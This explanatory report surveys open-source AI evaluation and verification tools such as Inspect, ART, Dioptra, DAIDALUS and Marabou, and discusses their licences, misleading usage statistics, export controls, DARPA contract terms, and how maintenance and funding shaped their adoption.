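The licences and version numbers come mainly from the projects' own pages and from package registries, the public indexes from which programmers install software. Newer versions may exist. The number for Inspect, 0.3.285, is the minimum version required by Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the November release of Inspect's library of tests.

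### Why stars and downloads mislead

The last column names users where possible, because the usual statistics are poor measures of use. A star on GitHub, the website that hosts the code for most of these projects, is a kind of bookmark that takes one click to add and that few people ever remove. In June 2026, ART had 6,028 stars, according to OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, and Inspect had 2,170, according to Good First Issue. But users had been able to star ART since 2018 and Inspect only since 2024. SRI's *PVS Specification and Verification System* has 183 stars, although NASA has relied on PVS for about three decades.

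Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a tool. The pepy.tech page *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* lists 27,716 downloads of ART in 30 days, including automated ones. Many software projects reinstall everything they depend on each time they run their tests. A project that did this 50 times a day would download ART 1,500 times in 30 days, so fewer than 20 such projects could account for the whole figure.

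Download counts probably understate Copilot's use. The registry page by Dedden, Pike and colleagues (2026), *copilot-language*, shows 184 downloads in 30 days. But an engineer can download Copilot once and use it to generate many monitors, and the drone carries the generated C program, not Copilot itself. The registry also does not count people who get Copilot through Fedora, a version of Linux.

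Neither number separates use in a student project from use in an aircraft maker's safety case. It is better evidence when a named organisation has given something up to use the tool.

### Who owns code that a government wrote?

An open-source licence is a copyright owner's permission to copy and change a program, usually on a few conditions. US law complicates this because federal employees' work has no copyright within the United States, while contractors' work does.

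Dioptra contains code written by NIST employees and by contractors. NIST's *Dioptra* explains that the contractors licensed or assigned their copyright to NIST, and that NIST may hold copyright abroad in the parts its own employees wrote. An American company could therefore copy an employee's file without a licence, while a British company might need NIST's permission. NIST offers everything in which it holds copyright under CC BY 4.0, which requires users to give credit. This licence is an unusual choice for software. It excludes patent rights, and Creative Commons, which wrote it, advises programmers to use a different one.

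NASA released DAIDALUS under its own licence, the NASA Open Source Agreement. Using the software means accepting the licence's terms, which make the US government a beneficiary of every later redistribution. Short, common licences such as MIT and BSD have neither provision. NASA may have wanted a contract because a contract can bind people even where no copyright exists. The Free Software Foundation objects to another clause, which requires changes to be the contributor's "original creation", because programmers often improve software by adding code from elsewhere.

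Companies have used DAIDALUS despite these terms. According to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Technology Transfer of Detect-and-AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems (DAIDALUS)*, UPS and Raytheon put a version of it into a drone delivery system, and the Naval Air Systems Command added it to a ground-based system for avoiding other aircraft. The consortium gave DAIDALUS an award, so its account is probably flattering, but the uses it describes are specific. The DO-365 standard includes the software as its reference implementation, which gives companies that have to meet the standard a good reason to read an unfamiliar licence.

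NASA does not always license its software under its own agreement. Copilot has a BSD licence, and *ogma-language-copilot* (Perez and Goodloe, 2026) lists Apache 2.0 for Ogma, the NASA tool that turns requirements into Copilot monitors. Apache 2.0 is about as permissive as MIT but also gives users a licence to any patents that cover the contributors' work.

PVS has become much easier to obtain. SRI's *PVS License Agreement* (1999) required each new user to sign a form and return it to a named person in California. In April 2024, Ecosyste.ms listed PVS under a GPL licence, which obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. LinuxLinks' *Best Free and Open Source Proof Assistants* now lists it under a BSD licence, which has no such condition. If both listings are right, SRI has relaxed the terms twice.

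Free code can still be expensive to run. NNV, for example, needs a licence for MATLAB, a commercial product, as Ladner and colleagues note. Marabou avoids this problem because it has a free solver built in. Wu and colleagues say that an optional commercial solver can make it more efficient.

### What delays or blocks a release

Everything in NASA's software catalogue is free of charge, but NASA (2021) sorts the programs into release categories, and only some are open source. Others are available only to "U.S. persons", who need written approval to pass them on, and some are only for work on behalf of the US government.

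Export controls are one reason for these limits. Under US rules, showing controlled source code to a foreign colleague can count as an export, even if both people work in the same US office. A research team with members from several countries may therefore need legal advice before its members can share a draft of their own tool with each other.

Security review also takes time. A NASA release form includes questions about whether the code contains personal information and whether anyone has checked it for security and privacy risks before release. These questions are sensible, but answering them may take a long time when a tool has only one maintainer.

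A project can also publish its code but refuse other people's changes. The Copilot team announced in January 2025 that it was accepting outside code "again". Inspect's library of tests has become more restrictive and is now open to changes only from pre-approved contributors. Other users can report faults and upload logs that show them.

Test data is harder to release than code. NIST has to withhold the photographs in its current face recognition tests from developers, and many of the photographs come from visa applications and police files.

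### Contract terms at DARPA

An agency that pays for a tool can decide before it is written whether it will be open. DARPA's practice varies between programmes. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* lists ART and the Armory test platform among the programme's public results.

CLARA, the programme that combines machine learning with logic, also calls for open-source software, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics. Openness is useful within the programme because some teams have to build a library that connects the other teams' systems.

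AI Forge's terms are weaker. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) told universities that members would share the results among themselves, "preferably" under a liberal licence such as MIT, and that universities unwilling to share should not respond. A team could apparently meet this condition by giving its tool only to other members, which are US universities, frontier AI companies and US government bodies. AISI and independent auditors would then not get it, although the auditors need tools for testing AI agents at least as much as the companies do.

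Attack tools from SABER, DARPA's red-team programme for military vehicles, may stay entirely restricted, like its results. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also contains attacks, but it mostly implements methods that researchers had already published, so keeping it private would have protected very little.

These terms don't establish who will maintain the software. A university can fully meet an open-source requirement by publishing its code on the last day of the project and doing no further work on it.

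### How Inspect displaced other tools

AISI tests companies' products, so it had a particular reason to publish Inspect. OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) argues that open code helps build trust because independent researchers can review it. They can check how Inspect runs a model and records its score, even if AISI keeps some of the test questions secret.

The best evidence of Inspect's success is that two organisations replaced their own software with it. One of them, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on a private framework. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo hesitated because moving its existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo would also have less control over the design and might wait longer for new features.

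Apollo tried Inspect for three months and decided to switch to it. Apollo expected Inspect to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and hoped that a common format would make tests easier to share. The maintainers also impressed Apollo by often answering complicated questions within minutes or hours and adding many requested features by the next morning. Apollo expected them to keep maintaining the software for at least a few years.

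METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether frontier models could cause catastrophes, had its own open-source tool, Vivaria, but now recommends Inspect for new projects. A METR staff member told AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to its evaluations, and METR has built a platform called Hawk for running Inspect tests in the cloud. Hawk's 52 stars on GitHub would be a very poor guide to its importance.

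Governments and companies also use Inspect. America's CAISI based its own Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, on the public version in Inspect's library. Anthropic built Petri on Inspect, and AISI lists extensions from Transluce, Fulcrum Research and others. By mid-2026 more than 240 people had contributed to Inspect's code.

Inspect also changes quickly. AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) shows ten releases in August 2026. AI companies keep changing their models and the ways programs connect to them, so a testing tool left unchanged for a year would be of little use.

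In 2026 AISI also published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the systems around Inspect, including secure places to run untrusted code, controls on spending and the computers needed for the largest open-weight models. AISI says every serious testing team otherwise has to build these from scratch.

#### Short of money for the tests

Inspect's library of tests, Inspect Evals, has had less reliable support. In autumn 2025 its managers asked AISI to fund three full-time staff and received funding for 1.2, according to Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*. The contract was worth £53,000 for three months, a tiny fraction of AISI's budget. The managers expected to have about two-thirds of the programming time they needed just to answer bug reports and review changes promptly.

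The shortage affected governments' own testing. Users at AISI and CAISI said they could not always trust the library's versions of tests, so they spent time rechecking them. Some tests crashed, and others failed silently, for example because a tool was badly set up. Silent failures could make a model look less capable than it is. An update to a widely used library from the company Hugging Face stopped some tests from working.

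Arcadia Impact raised the $50,000 it appealed for, partly from Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. He wrote that a larger funder should give hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Generality Labs, a nonprofit in London, now maintains the library, which has grown from about 90 tests in September 2025 to more than 200.

### How ART moved to a foundation

IBM released ART in 2018 and gave it in June 2020 to LF AI & Data, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software. VentureBeat's *When is ART useful* reports that IBM continued to develop the toolbox as part of DARPA's GARD programme. ART therefore had staff from IBM, money from DARPA and a neutral host in LF AI & Data at the same time.

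The foundation helped with legal questions, events and publicity. In December 2021 it promoted ART to its highest level, partly because several organisations contributed to the project and its decision-making procedures were open. By then 343 people had contributed code. According to the foundation's announcement, Intel, General Motors, MITRE and Johns Hopkins University were among the organisations that used ART or contributed to it. A Microsoft engineer said that Counterfit, the company's tool for testing the security of AI systems, built on frameworks like ART.

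It is easier for competitors to contribute to a tool if a neutral organization manages it. Microsoft has less reason to worry about depending on IBM's software if IBM cannot close it or change its direction alone. Anthropic also cited neutrality when it transferred Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026. It wanted people to see Petri's results as neutral, which would be difficult if Anthropic controlled the tool used to evaluate its own models. Meridian's founder, JJ Allaire, also created Inspect.

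But the move did not guarantee steady development of ART. As of June 2026, its latest listed release was almost a year old, and nobody had changed the main code for about six months. ART may be mature, since many attacks on image classifiers no longer change much. Researchers have also turned to language models, for which Inspect and Microsoft's PyRIT are more obvious choices. More than a third of ART's recent downloads were of older versions, which suggests that some users run code they have not updated.

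ART had more contributors in 2021 than Inspect had in 2026, but Inspect is now much more active. Staff at AISI, METR and Apollo need it for their next tests.

### Does openness or maintenance matter more?

All ten tools in the table have public code, so openness alone cannot explain why some have many more known users than others. Maintenance alone cannot explain it either. Dioptra has been open since 2022, although it remained in pre-release until July 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. NIST still works on it, but its package page lists only possible users, such as buyers and auditors, and names no actual ones. Dioptra may have users who have not said so publicly, but no known adoption is comparable to Apollo's or METR's switch to Inspect.

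A tool also needs people with a pressing reason to use it. The aviation standard gives people that reason to use DAIDALUS, which also needs less maintenance because the geometry of two aircraft does not change. Maintenance matters far more for a fast-moving subject such as language models, and Apollo emphasized the people behind Inspect when explaining its decision.

University tools often fail at this stage. Arcadia Impact says that without its library, people would have to run unmaintained research code from many separate projects. Researchers usually wrote that code for one paper, not for a government about to test an unreleased model. Some tools disappear because better ones replace them. Marabou, for example, began as a complete rewrite of Reluplex by much the same group. Isac (2026), in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, was still teaching people to install and use Marabou in July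 2026.

Companies also abandon tools. In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robots for research on safe learning. The company later archived the project and told users to expect no updates. Because the code was public, researchers at Peking University could build a maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

Amazon maintains Zelkova, a private tool, and builds it into its products, so it runs far more often than any tool in the table is known to run. But a rival cloud company or a government auditor cannot take it and use it elsewhere, and if Amazon stopped running it, nobody outside the company could get it running again.

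Whether people use a tool this year therefore seems to depend more on maintenance than on openness, but openness determines whether anyone else can keep it going when the maintainer leaves. AI agents are making openness more valuable because they can now cheaply repair and update abandoned code if its licence allows it. A trusted maintainer still has to decide which changes to accept in a program used to judge whether an AI model is safe.
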